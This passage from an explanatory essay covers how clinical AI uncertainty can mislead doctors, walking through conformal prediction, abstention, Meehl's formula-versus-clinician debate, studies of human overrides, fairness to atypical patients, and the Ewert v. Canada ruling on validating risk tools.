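The researchers then removed the right answer from every question and added the option "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose this option for only 19% of the questions, and GPT-4o for 38%. The test is a little unfair, because the correct answer was missing, not the information needed to determine it. GPT-5's average confidence fell from 81% to 69%, which gave some warning, but 69% is still far too high for a model that was wrong on 81% of the questions.

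### The risk behind a likely label

A model with well-calibrated probabilities can still mislead a doctor who sees only its most likely answer. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (Humpherys and Jones, 2026) gives an example from BI-RADS, a standard system for reporting breast images. Category 3, "probably benign", is for lesions with a cancer risk of at most about 2%. Category 4A, "low suspicion", covers risks above 2% and up to 10%.

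In the example, a model gives a 70% probability that a reference radiologist would put a lesion in category 3 and a 30% probability of category 4A. Cancer occurs in 1% of category 3 lesions and 6% of category 4A lesions. Of 1,000 lesions with this output, 700 would be in category 3, including 7 cancers, and 300 would be in category 4A, including 18 cancers. The total is 25 cancers, a risk of 2.5%. Category 3, "probably benign", is the most likely label, but the risk is above the 2% limit for that label. It stays above the limit until the probability of category 3 reaches 80%.

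A doctor who receives only the label doesn't learn that the lesion has a 30% probability of being in the more dangerous category. She is also likely to assume that it carries the 1% risk of category 3 lesions, although it is only 70% likely to be one.

The difference can be much larger when an unlikely condition is deadly. In another of their examples, a patient with chest discomfort has a 52% probability of gastroesophageal disease, such as reflux, and a combined 30% probability of three serious conditions. Patients who have gastroesophageal disease have a 0.1% risk of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days. This patient's risk, weighting each condition's risk by its probability, is 5.6%, more than fifty times as high. Aortic dissection, a tear in the body's main artery, has a probability of only 4% but accounts for over a third of the total risk.

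Adding the leading diagnosis's probability to the label doesn't solve this. Two patients might both have a 70% probability of the same mild condition. If one has a 30% probability of a condition with a 2% risk of death, and the other has a 30% probability of a condition with a 90% risk, their overall risks of death would be about 1% and 28%.

These numbers are hypothetical, so they don't show how often a label hides a high risk in practice. The calculation also assumes that every lesion in a category is equally dangerous. That is doubtful for borderline lesions, since a category 3 lesion that looks almost like 4A may well be more dangerous than a typical category 3 lesion. Humpherys and Jones acknowledge that when this assumption fails, the weighted risk can be less accurate than the label's. They also don't suggest moving the lesion to 4A, because a radiologist's category is an assessment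 of the image, not a range of calculated risks.

### Prediction sets

*Conformal prediction* replaces a model's single answer with a list of answers that includes the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The version below, *split conformal prediction*, works with any model that outputs probabilities.

1. Take nine past patients whom the developers did not use to train the model and whose diagnoses doctors have confirmed.
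2. Note the probability the model gave to each patient's correct diagnosis. Say these are 0.91, 0.85, 0.80, 0.72, 0.66, 0.58, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.12.
3. For a 90% guarantee, use the lowest of the nine, 0.12, as the cut-off.
4. For a new patient, list every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.12.

If the model gives the new patient 0.60 for pneumonia, 0.25 for heart failure, 0.10 for a pulmonary embolism and 0.05 for chronic lung disease, her list is "pneumonia or heart failure".

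The guarantee depends on the new patient and the nine past patients coming from the same population. Each of the ten is then equally likely to be the one whose correct diagnosis got the lowest probability, so there is a nine-in-ten chance that it isn't the new patient. In that case, her correct diagnosis has a probability of at least 0.12 and is on the list. With 99 past patients, the cut-off would be the 90th highest value rather than the lowest.

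This argument doesn't assume that the model is good. A bad model gives low probabilities to correct diagnoses, which lowers the cut-off and makes the lists longer, so the length of the list is a useful signal. For numerical predictions, the same method uses the size of past errors to give a range, such as "your blood pressure will fall by 10 to 15 points".

The guarantee assumes that the new patient comes from the same population as the past ones, so it can fail under distribution shift. The cut-off also depends on which past patients the hospital used. With only nine past patients, there is a 5% chance that the list will contain the correct diagnosis for fewer than 72% of future patients. With 999, the percentage would usually be between 88% and 92%.

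The 90% is an average over cases. If 900 of 1,000 patients are typical and 100 are atypical, the lists could contain the truth for 855 of the typical patients (95%) and 45 of the atypical ones (45%), and the guarantee would still hold exactly. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, point out that a doctor's ranges could be right for 95% of all patients but for none of those under 25. This could happen if patients under 25 made up no more than 5% of the total.

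A guarantee that 90% of lists include the correct diagnosis is an average over all lists, and it may not hold for each kind of list. Suppose 700 of 1,000 patients get a list with one diagnosis, and the other 300 get a list of every possible diagnosis, which always includes the correct one. All 100 errors then fall among the 700, so the one-diagnosis lists are right 86% of the time. The doctor is most likely to act on these short lists, which are less reliable than the guarantee suggests.

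### Why no method can guarantee 90% for every person

A patient would prefer a stronger guarantee, that the range has a 90% chance of being right for people with exactly her age, test results and history. Vovk in 2012, and Lei and Wasserman in 2014, proved that this is impossible in any useful sense without assumptions about the population. Barber and colleagues restate the result: a method that guaranteed this for every possible population would have to give almost every patient ranges of infinite average length, which are no more useful than a prediction that her blood pressure will change by some amount.

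The proof applies when the data include measurements so fine that no two patients match exactly, so the data contain no one else with this patient's exact values. Unless the method assumes that similar patients have similar outcomes, it can't rule out that people with exactly her values respond quite differently. The proof is a formal version of the problem of the narrowest reference class.

Barber and colleagues then asked whether a weaker guarantee was possible, one that covers every group making up at least a certain share of the population rather than every individual. One crude way to get 95% for every group of at least 10% is to require 99.5% overall. Only 0.5% of all patients then get a wrong range, and even if they all belong to the same 10% group, they are only 5% of it. The researchers proved that no method can do essentially better than this.

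They describe the resulting ranges as extremely wide, but the width depends on the model's errors. If the errors follow a bell curve, raising coverage from 95% to 99.5% makes a range 43% wider, so a 5-point range for blood pressure becomes about 7 points. Protecting groups as small as 1% of patients makes the range 78% wider than at 95% and requires data from at least 1,999 past patients. A doctor might accept that for blood pressure. If the model occasionally makes very large errors, the ranges can grow far more.

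Under the theorem, a model could still be 95% reliable for every patient, but no finite dataset could prove it without further assumptions. Doctors usually assume that similar patients have similar outcomes, and under such assumptions coverage for individuals can approach the target as the data grow. The assumption is hardest to check for unusual patients, because there are few similar ones.

### Guarantees for chosen groups

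A hospital can do better by naming in advance the groups it cares about. The simplest method is to find a separate cut-off for each group. In the example with 45% coverage for atypical patients, the hospital would lower their cut-off, making their lists longer, until 90% of those lists contained the correct diagnosis. But groups can overlap, so a woman of 85 could have one cut-off as a woman and another as a patient over 80.

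*Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) solves this by fitting the adjustments for all the groups together. The patient gets one cut-off that depends on every listed group she belongs to, and the guarantee holds within each of those groups. The method is closely related to multicalibration but applies to the coverage of prediction sets instead of average predictions.

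In the basic version, coverage within each group is at least 90%. The excess over 90% is at most the number of groups divided by the product of *n* + 1 and the group's share of the population, where *n* is the number of past patients. With ten groups and 1,999 past patients, the excess for a group that makes up half the population is at most 1 percentage point. For a group that makes up 5%, the limit is 10 points, so coverage could be anywhere from 90% to 100%. Small groups still get at least 90% coverage, but their patients' lists may be too long to be of much use. A version with a random element gives exactly 90% coverage.

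The method can also protect against covariate shift, such as a move to a hospital with older patients, if the hospital specifies the possible shifts beforehand, but it doesn't cover concept shift.

Small groups remain difficult for these methods. In *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025), which also allows overlapping groups, the error in a group's coverage shrinks with the square root of the average number of past cases per group, so halving the error takes four times as many cases. Someone also has to choose the groups. If they leave out a characteristic that is important for a patient, that patient is covered only by the averages for the groups they did choose.

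### Flagging patients unlike the training data

A model may give a patient a 50% probability of illness because half of the thousands of similar patients in its training data were ill, or because it had no similar patients to learn from. Sargeant and colleagues call uncertainty from randomness in the outcome *aleatoric*, and uncertainty from the limits of the model and its data *epistemic*. A detector of unusual cases, often called an *out-of-distribution detector*, is designed to identify patients whose predictions have epistemic uncertainty.

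A simple detector measures how far the new patient's inputs are from those of the patients in the training data. It might flag anyone further away than 99% of those patients were. If their average age was 65 with a standard deviation of 12 years, the detector would probably flag a 23-year-old, who is 3.5 standard deviations below the average. The flag gives the doctor a reason to doubt the model's output, which the probability alone might not.

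The result depends on how the detector measures distance. A height of 1.90 metres is not very unusual, nor is a weight of 50 kilograms, but very few people have both. A detector that checks each feature separately would miss such a patient. Another option is to run several models and flag patients for whom their estimates differ. Among the ovarian tumour patients Barreñada and colleagues studied, the range of estimates was much wider for some than for others, so it varies enough to be a possible signal. But models trained on the same records can all make the same error.

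A flag also doesn't show that the model is wrong. The detector may flag a scan because it came from a new machine, even though the model reads it well. A flag means there is little evidence about such patients, and the doctor still doesn't know the model's error rate for them.

Failing to flag an unreliable case is a more serious problem, because some of the worst cases look ordinary. If two hospitals measure tumours differently, "40 millimetres" can mean different sizes but is a normal value at both. A decisive fact that is missing from the record can't affect the case's distance from the training data.

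A model also can't detect label shift from a single case. Humpherys and Jones suppose that their breast-imaging model was built where categories 3 and 4A occur in a ratio of 90 to 10, and that a clinic with a ratio of 60 to 40 now uses it. An image with a 70% probability of category 3 and 30% of category 4A in the original setting should get 28% and 72% at the clinic, and a cancer risk of 4.6% instead of 2.5%, though nothing about the image is unusual. Dolphin and Knowles cite research in which dermatology models were applied to patients' own photographs instead of clinicians'. The main source of error was the different mix of conditions, not image quality, so a detector that checked for blurred or badly lit photographs would have missed most of the error.

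### Withholding the output

A system that uses *abstention* shows the model's output only if one of these signals, the model's uncertainty, is below a threshold. Sargeant and colleagues measure uncertainty by *entropy*, which for a yes-or-no prediction with probability *p* is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and peaks at 1 when *p* is 50%. With a threshold of 0.72, the system would withhold predictions between about 20% and 80%.

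Even when withholding works, it hides some correct answers. In the earlier example with 100 answers, the model was right on 72 of the 80 it gave at 95% confidence and on 11 of the 20 it gave at 70%. Hiding the 20 less confident answers raises the accuracy of what the doctor sees from 83% to 90%, but the doctor loses 11 correct answers. If the model is overconfident, the rule hides too few answers. A threshold of 90% confidence would have let through almost every wrong answer from GPT-5.6 Sol in the audit above.

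Developers usually estimate the benefit of abstention by assuming that a doctor who gets no output decides as she would have without any AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, with 259 clinicians from nine American states. The clinicians treated written cases based on 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, the model predicted whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were causes, for a total of 135 predictions. It was about 10% accurate on 28 of them and about 91% accurate on the other 107.

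Each clinician first treated three patients without AI. For the next six patients, 125 clinicians saw every prediction, and 134 saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of any of the 28 poor predictions. The researchers used the confirmed diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide. The experiment therefore tested how people react to abstention when the system hides almost exactly the right predictions, which no real system can do.

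| | No AI | All predictions shown | Poor predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The 28 poor predictions** | | | |
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments not given (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| **The other 107 predictions** | | | |
| Correct treatment decisions | 76% | 81% | 83% |

Showing clinicians the poor predictions lowered their accuracy on those decisions by 12 percentage points. Withholding them recovered 5 of those points and brought unneeded treatments back to about the level without AI. Average accuracy over all 135 predictions, weighted by their number, was roughly 73% without AI, 75% with everything shown and 77% with the poor predictions withheld. Withholding therefore helped overall, but it did not prevent the increase in missed treatments. Clinicians still missed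 needed treatments at a rate 11 points higher than without AI, about the same rate as when they saw the wrong predictions.

Tiredness or practice could explain part of the rise in false negatives, because the cases without AI always came first, although false negatives did not rise on the other 107 predictions. The confidence intervals are also wide (31% to 53% for the 42%), and the study's main planned outcome was diagnosis, not treatment. For diagnosis, withholding brought accuracy back to 62%, against 63% without AI, and the rise in false negatives from 39% to 46% was not statistically significant.

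Jabbour and colleagues suggest that when the model withholds a prediction about a condition, clinicians may take this as a sign that the patient doesn't have it, even though everyone in that group had to confirm beforehand that a deferral did not mean this. Clinicians might also give more weight to the conditions for which they could see a prediction. The rise was 13 points among those who had never used such tools and 2 points among those who had, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the researchers did not test the difference. If the pattern is real, it matters for patients because missing a needed antibiotic can do more harm than giving an unnecessary one.

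Sargeant and colleagues prefer to show the uncertain prediction with a warning, which they call *selective friction*. This keeps the information that abstention discards. It also means that whether someone gets an AI-assisted decision doesn't depend on how much data the model had on people like them. They accept that people often misread uncertainty and that nobody yet knows whether the warnings improve decisions. Jabbour and colleagues' experiment doesn't show whether they do, because no group saw the poor predictions with a warning.

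## Following the model every time or overriding it in some cases

When a doctor disagrees with a model's output, she can follow it anyway or override it. A hospital can leave that choice to her, or it can tell its doctors to follow the model every time. A policy of always following the model will sometimes make her act on an answer she has good reason to think is wrong. It can still produce fewer mistakes overall if her overrides would have been wrong often enough.

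### Meehl's case for the formula

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of making predictions about a person. A clinician can judge the facts, or a formula can combine them in the same way for everybody. He reviewed between 16 and 20 studies comparing the two, and concluded that in all but one the formula did about as well as the clinicians or better.

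By the 1990s there were 136 such studies on many kinds of prediction. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) found that the formula was almost always at least as accurate as the clinicians. The formula was more accurate in 64 comparisons, the clinicians were more accurate in 8, and the other 64 were roughly tied. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas were substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clinicians in 6% to 16%. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which analyzed 67 studies of mental health practitioners, also found formulas somewhat more accurate.

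These results are consistent, but most of them compare a formula with people who work without it, rather than with people who can override it. A doctor who sees the formula's answer and occasionally changes it could in principle do better than both the formula and a doctor working without it, because she keeps the formula's advantage in ordinary cases and adds what she knows in the others.

*Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) describes a study by Leli and Filskov in which clinicians used intelligence test results to judge whether patients had a progressive brain disorder. A statistical rule was right in 83% of new cases. Experienced clinicians were right in 58% without the rule and 75% when they could see its conclusions. Seeing the rule's conclusions made them much more accurate, but they would have been right more often if they had followed it every time.

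Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who are free to make exceptions to the rule make too many, and so introduce more errors than they correct. They also thought that clinicians who made fewer exceptions might be more accurate than the rule, though nobody had tested this properly.

A careful doctor could make too many exceptions because she notices something unusual about almost every patient. She doesn't see how many earlier patients were just as unusual and still got a correct prediction. The argument for always following the model can therefore hold even if the model is sometimes wrong and some exceptions would be justified, as long as people are bad at choosing which exceptions to make.

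### The broken leg

Meehl accepted one kind of exception. In an example from the book, which he developed in a 1957 article, a sociologist has an equation that gives a 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. The sociologist then hears that the professor has just broken his leg. No sensible person would still use the 90% figure. Cases like this, in which a rare, decisive fact missing from the model makes its prediction wrong, became known as *broken-leg cases*.

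The fact is rare, so the model could not have learned from it. In Meehl's example, the sociologist built and tested the equation on 750 cases, none involving a broken leg. If one person in a thousand has a broken leg on a given evening, a sample of 750 has a 47% chance of including no one with a broken leg, and one or two examples would be too few to learn from. If a fact is common, developers can collect data on it and add it to the model, which is usually better than leaving each doctor to guess how much it matters.

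The broken leg is also decisive, because it would keep nearly everyone at home. A mild headache might lower the probability from 90% to 80%, and the best prediction would still be that the professor will go. The sociologist has no data on broken legs and cinemas, but he knows from elsewhere that a broken leg makes it hard to get about. A doctor who overrides a model because of a rare fact needs this kind of knowledge, since there are few similar patients to count.

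Finally, a fact justifies overriding the model only if the model's output doesn't already reflect it, directly or through something else the model measures. If a risk score includes a patient's blood pressure, a doctor who raises the score because the blood pressure is high counts the same fact twice. This error is harder to notice when the model works from an image, because the doctor can't easily tell which features affected the output.

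The young woman whose lungs failed after she took Bactrim is close to a broken-leg case. A doctor who suspected the rare drug reaction had good reason to disregard the lack of an alert from a warning system trained mostly on other kinds of lung failure.

A fixed formula has no input for a fact like a broken leg. A doctor using a language model can type it in and see whether the answer changes. If the answer changes sensibly, she no longer has to override anything. If it doesn't change, she still has to decide whether the model took the fact into account and it made no difference, or the model failed to take it into account.

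In 1957, Meehl advised going against the formula when the case was as clear as a broken leg, and otherwise very seldom. This advice is hard to apply because a doctor who overrides a model usually believes that her case is clear.

### How many wrong overrides cancel out the right ones

In the example of a thousand patients, a doctor's exceptions improve accuracy only if a large enough share of them are for atypical patients. The model correctly diagnoses 94% of the 900 typical patients and 60% of the 100 atypical ones, while the doctor correctly diagnoses 86% and 80%. Using her own answer instead of the model's therefore raises the chance of a correct diagnosis by 20 percentage points for an atypical patient and lowers it by 8 for a typical one.

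Suppose she recognizes 80% of the atypical patients. Using her own answers for those 80 people adds 80 × 0.20 = 16 correct diagnoses. If she also overrides the model for a share *f* of the typical patients, she loses 900 × *f* × 0.08 = 72*f* correct diagnoses. She does better than she would by always following the model only if *f* is below 16/72, or about 22%.

| | Atypical patients overridden | Typical patients overridden | Correct diagnoses per 1,000 |
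|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the model every time | 0% | 0% | 906 |
| Override for exactly the right patients | 100% | 0% | 926 |
| Few mistaken overrides | 80% | 5% | 918 |
| Break-even | 80% | 22% | 906 |
| Many mistaken overrides | 80% | 40% | 893 |
| Override 30% at random | 30% | 30% | 890 |
| Ignore the model | 100% | 100% | 854 |

At the break-even point she overrides the model for 280 patients, 200 of whom are typical. She can therefore be wrong about the patient's type in five out of seven overrides without doing harm overall, because a rightly chosen override gains two and a half times as much as a wrongly chosen one loses.

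The limit becomes much stricter when atypical patients are rarer. If there were only 20 of them in the thousand and she still recognized 80%, she could override the model for only about 4% of the typical patients before her exceptions lowered overall accuracy. In a true broken-leg case, the fact might apply to one patient in a thousand and raise the doctor's advantage to 90 points. Spotting that patient would gain her 0.9 of a correct diagnosis on average, but about 11 mistaken exceptions among the other 999 would cancel the gain. Meehl could therefore accept the broken-leg case and still advise against nearly every other exception.

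The 22% limit is based on the assumption that, within each group, which patients the doctor overrides the model for does not depend on whether she or the model is correct. This could easily be false, because an override changes the result only when she and the model disagree, and she may have some sense of when she is right.

Suppose the doctor and the model never misdiagnose the same typical patient. They then disagree about 180 of the 900, and the model is right about 126 of these and the doctor about 54. If she overrides the model in 90 of the disagreements and cannot tell when she is right, she corrects 27 errors and introduces 63, a net loss of 36, which matches the calculation for *f* = 50%. But if she overrides when she is most confident, and her confidence is a fairly good guide, she might correct 40 errors and introduce 50, a net loss of 10. She could then override the model for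 more than 22% of typical patients without doing worse overall than if she always followed it. If she is most confident when she is wrong, the limit is below 22%.

### What happens when professionals override

Studies of real overrides directly test whether people's decisions to go against a model turn out better than its advice would have. They seldom separate typical cases from atypical ones.

In some American courts, judges who decide whether to release a defendant before trial see an algorithm's recommendation and may depart from it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied these departures in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. A defendant in jail cannot miss a court date, so nobody can observe whether the detention was necessary. But chance largely determines which judge gets a case, and some judges release more people than others. The researchers therefore used the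 behavior of defendants released by lenient judges to help estimate what similar defendants would have done if stricter judges had released them.

"Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion" found that 90% of the judges it studied, who were making bail decisions, did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of these judges made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. There is some evidence that they made more use of relevant information the algorithm didn't have and overreacted less to striking events.

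A rule against overrides would therefore improve most of these judges' decisions but make the best judges' decisions worse. A court or hospital might prefer to allow overrides only from people who make them well, but it would have to find out who they are. For yes-or-no diagnoses, estimating the accuracy of one doctor's overrides to within 10 percentage points takes about 96 overrides with known outcomes. If she makes 20 a year, collecting that many would take nearly five years.

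In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had radiologists read chest X-rays with an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither. The history, which the AI did not have, improved the diagnoses, but the AI's predictions did not consistently improve them.

The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own opinion, and they treated it as separate evidence although it came from the same image. If a radiologist suspects pneumonia because of a shadow, and the AI predicts pneumonia because of the same shadow, that agreement should raise her confidence less than a blood test pointing to pneumonia would. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these errors, it is usually better to give a case to either the AI or a radiologist alone than to a radiologist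 with AI assistance. The benefit of the history fits Meehl's exception, since a doctor adds most when she has information that the model lacks.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found a similar pattern across a much wider range of tasks in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to do better than the person alone when the person was more accurate than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. A hospital that introduces a model because it is more accurate than its doctors is in the second situation.

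### Fourteen wrong overrides in every hundred cases

*Beyond AI advice*, a more recent preprint by Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), shows what people do when they disagree with an AI. The analysis covers ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements on 3,220 cases. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, finding lesions during a colonoscopy, predicting rearrest, and spotting fake hotel reviews. Every question had two possible answers, so when a person and the AI disagreed, one of them was right.

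People's first judgement differed from the AI's answer in about a third of cases. Out of every 100 cases, there were 21 disagreements in which the AI was right and 13 in which it was wrong. People who saw the AI's advice switched to it in 34% of the disagreements where it was right and 20% of those where it was wrong, so they were only slightly able to tell good advice from bad.

Berger and colleagues compared this with a procedure they call the *hybrid confirmation tree*. A person and the AI judge the case separately. If they agree, their shared answer is the decision. If they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. The study's rates imply roughly these results for the 34 disagreements in every 100 cases.

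| | Right, of the 21 where the AI is right | Right, of the 13 where the AI is wrong | Total right, of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the AI every time | 21 | 0 | 21 |
| Person decides after seeing the AI's advice | 7.1 | 10.4 | 17.5 |
| Second person breaks the tie | 14.9 | 6.1 | 21 |
| Person never follows the AI | 0 | 13 | 13 |

People who saw the advice overrode it in about 24 of every 100 cases, and about 14 of those overrides replaced a right answer with a wrong one. On a yes-or-no question, overriding improves accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are right, and here about 43% were. Dawes, Faust and Meehl's claim that people make too many exceptions seems to hold for these newer systems too, at least on average.

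The tiebreak procedure was more accurate than giving people AI advice in all ten datasets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points in the pooled data. But in the table it was only as accurate as following the AI every time. The table also averages over quite different tasks, and in some of them people with advice did better than the AI alone. The researchers calculated the tiebreak results from judgements that people had already made without AI, so a trial in a working clinic could turn out differently.

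The remedy for bad overrides depends on the task. People judging hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone, while the AI was right 87% of the time, so they would have done much better by overriding it less. For book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%. Following the AI more often would not have helped much there, and people would have needed to get better at telling when it was wrong. Explanations didn't reliably help them do this. The tiebreak was still more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons where the AI also explained its answer.

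A second opinion also costs money. The procedure needed a tiebreaker in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Compared with a first judge of middling ability using AI advice, adding a tiebreaker from the top third raised accuracy by 9.7 points, while adding one from the bottom third lowered it by 3.3. It would make sense for a hospital that tries this to save its senior doctors for the disagreements.

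Another drawback is that when the AI was wrong, the tiebreak was about 12 points less accurate than giving people the AI's advice. It was more accurate on average because the AI was right 77% of the time. If the AI's errors fall mostly on one group of patients, the procedure could improve diagnosis for the population as a whole but worsen it for that group.

### Whether a better policy is fair to the patients it fails

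Barreñada and colleagues found that good models can estimate very different risks for the same patient, but they still think doctors should use such models. They argue that clinical benefit at the population level is "sufficient to warrant" basing decisions on a model, even if an equally useful model would recommend the opposite treatment for the same patient. They would tell patients about this uncertainty and have doctors discuss the decision with them instead of letting the model dictate it.

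Berz thinks benefit to the population is not enough. If only overall accuracy counts, most patients may gain while people who are under-represented in the training data, such as racial minorities and those with rare conditions, are misdiagnosed more often. She describes this as a calculation in which "the few are sacrificed for the many".

A defender of the policy can reply that it sacrifices nobody. Before any of the thousand patients knows which type she is, her chance of a correct diagnosis is 90.6% if the hospital always follows the model and 85.4% if it always follows the doctor. Each patient would choose the model out of self-interest. The patients it misdiagnoses accepted the same favourable odds as everyone else and were unlucky. The economist John Harsanyi used this kind of reasoning in the 1950s to argue that a society should aim for the highest average welfare.

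This reply works well for the uncertainty Barreñada and colleagues describe. If two equally good models give conflicting results for a patient's tumour, and nobody can tell which is wrong, the patient has no reason to think she in particular would do better under another policy. A doctor's unaided judgement is also uncertain, so refusing to use either model wouldn't protect her.

This argument works much less well for the patients Berz has in mind. Once a patient learns that she is atypical, she knows her chances are 60% with the model and 80% with the doctor, so the choice she would have made in ignorance is no longer a good reason for her to accept the model. She may never have been ignorant, since someone born with a rare disease has known about it for much longer than the hospital has had the model. If we tell her that she would have agreed to the policy had she not known about her disease,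 we are asking her to ignore the most relevant fact about her case.

The gains and losses also don't necessarily even out over a person's lifetime. Someone with an oddly placed tumour may be a typical patient for every other model used in their care. But someone from an ethnic group that is scarce in many datasets may lose out repeatedly.

If doctors can tell who is atypical, though, the hospital doesn't have to sacrifice one group of patients for the other. It can use the model or the doctor, whichever is more accurate for each type of patient. The moral problem is hardest when doctors can recognize atypical patients but also mistake some typical patients for atypical ones.

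The doctor in the earlier table overrides the model for 80% of atypical patients and 40% of typical ones. Compared with following the model every time, her overrides raise accuracy from 60% to 76% for atypical patients and lower it from 94% to 90.8% for typical ones. The total number of correct diagnoses falls from 906 to 893. A patient who didn't know her type would want the hospital to forbid these overrides, while one who knew she was atypical would want it to allow them. Someone who cares only about the number of correct diagnoses would also forbid them. Someone who gives more weight to large individual losses might not, since a ban would lower accuracy by 16 points for atypical patients and raise it by about 3 for typical ones.

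Before choosing between these, the hospital should try to bring down the 40%, for example by writing some exceptions into the policy. If tests have shown that the model does worse than the hospital's doctors for patients who have had part of a lung removed, the hospital can tell doctors not to rely on the model for those patients. This helps a badly served group without leaving every doctor free to decide that her patient is special. Broken-leg cases are too varied to list in advance, so doctors would still need some freedom to override, but the hospital could ask them to record the decisive fact and later check how those cases turned out.

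A written exception requires evidence, and many groups have not been studied. A patient from an untested group can't show that she would do better with the doctor, so the argument from what she would have chosen beforehand still has some force in her case. But it has that force because no one knows how well the model performs for her group, and the hospital may be able to find out. If the hospital could do so at a reasonable cost and decides not to, it can't fairly use her uncertainty about how she will fare under the policy to justify it.

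## Legal rules on applying group-level tools to a person

For nearly two decades, Canada's prison service used assessment tools on prisoners without checking whether the tools worked for some of them, although it could have. A prisoner sued, and the Supreme Court of Canada's decision in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018) is the clearest ruling on this kind of failure. Courts and legislators elsewhere have mostly asked for other safeguards, such as a warning to the judge or a decision by a doctor.

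### Ewert v. Canada

Jeffrey Ewert, who is Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, was serving life sentences for a murder and an attempted murder. He objected to five tools that the Correctional Service of Canada used to assess him. One, the Hare Psychopathy Checklist, is a test for psychopathy that psychologists also use to predict reoffending. The other four estimate the risk of violent or sexual reoffending. For each tool, an assessor works through a set list of items to reach a score, so the tools are much simpler than a machine-learning model. Researchers had developed and tested them mostly on non-Indigenous people. The prison service considered such scores when deciding Ewert's security level, parole and escorted absences from prison.

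Ewert first complained in April 2000. The service acknowledged that it knew of no research validating the tools for Indigenous prisoners and said it would get an outside opinion, but never did. In 2005 it closed his complaint, telling him it was reviewing its assessment tools. Courts rejected his first legal challenge in 2007 and 2008, partly because this review was under way. When the rest of his case came to trial in 2015, there was still no evidence that the service had finished the review.

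Ewert's expert witness, Stephen Hart, was one of the psychologists who had questioned the use of such scores for individuals, but at the trial he raised a different problem. He testified that the tools probably worked somewhat differently for Indigenous people, but that he couldn't say whether the difference was small enough to tolerate or profound. The government's expert testified that the tools were valid for Indigenous offenders, but the judge found her evidence of little help. Nobody had measured a deficit in how the tools performed for Indigenous people, so the problem was a lack of evidence.

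By law, the service must take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that the information it uses about an offender is as accurate as possible. The Federal Court of Appeal ruled against Ewert in 2016 because he hadn't proved that the tools gave, or were likely to give, false results for Indigenous people. The Supreme Court of Canada held, by seven votes to two, that this was the wrong test. Ewert had to prove only that the service had not taken all reasonable steps to avoid relying on inaccurate information. In practice, a prisoner may have to show some reason to doubt the tools to prove this.

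The choice between these tests matters most when evidence is missing. To meet the appeal court's test, a prisoner would need a study of how the tools perform on Indigenous offenders. The prison service holds the records for such a study, so under that test it could have protected itself by not doing one.

The government also argued that the duty covered only record-keeping, so the service complied if it recorded the scores correctly. And it argued that a statistical score can't be accurate or inaccurate, since it only predicts more or less well. Justice Richard Wagner, writing for the majority, rejected both arguments. The government defended these tools as objective because researchers can validate them, and Wagner thought this was all the more reason to expect the service to check them. He also saw no difficulty in applying a duty of accuracy to predictions, since it means relying on scores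 that predict strongly rather than poorly.

"All reasonable steps" doesn't mean all possible steps, and what is reasonable depends on the context. Several facts counted against the service:

- It had known about the concern since 2000.
- It had studied some of its other tools for the same problem and stopped using them on Indigenous prisoners.
- Researchers in other jurisdictions had tested at least some of the five tools on cultural minorities.
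- A Canadian study would have been difficult but feasible.
- In the meantime, the service went on using the scores without qualification.

The majority also relied on a part of the same act that requires prison policies to respect cultural differences and respond to the needs of Indigenous people. Indigenous prisoners were already more likely to receive high security classifications and served more of their sentences before their first release. Overestimating their risk could worsen these disparities and keep prisoners out of Indigenous programs that require a low security rating, while underestimating it would endanger the public.

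Under the ruling, the service can keep using the tools on Indigenous prisoners if it researches whether they work differently for this group and by how much. Depending on the results, it may have to stop using them or change how it uses them. A plain-language summary by the court's staff, *Ewert v. Canada (Correctional Service)* (2018), begins by stating that prison authorities must show that the tools are effective for Indigenous inmates. That is stricter than the judgment, which requires the service to find out whether they are. The ruling also left every past decision about Ewert in place, so he would have to challenge those separately.

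Ewert lost his constitutional claims for lack of evidence, although the same lack of research was enough to establish a breach of the statute. He argued that using the tools on Indigenous prisoners was arbitrary and overbroad, which would violate section 7 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. To win on that claim, he had to prove that for these prisoners the scores had no rational connection to predicting reoffending, but Hart had accepted that the bias might be small. His equality claim under section 15 failed because nobody had shown that the tools overestimate the risk Indigenous prisoners pose.

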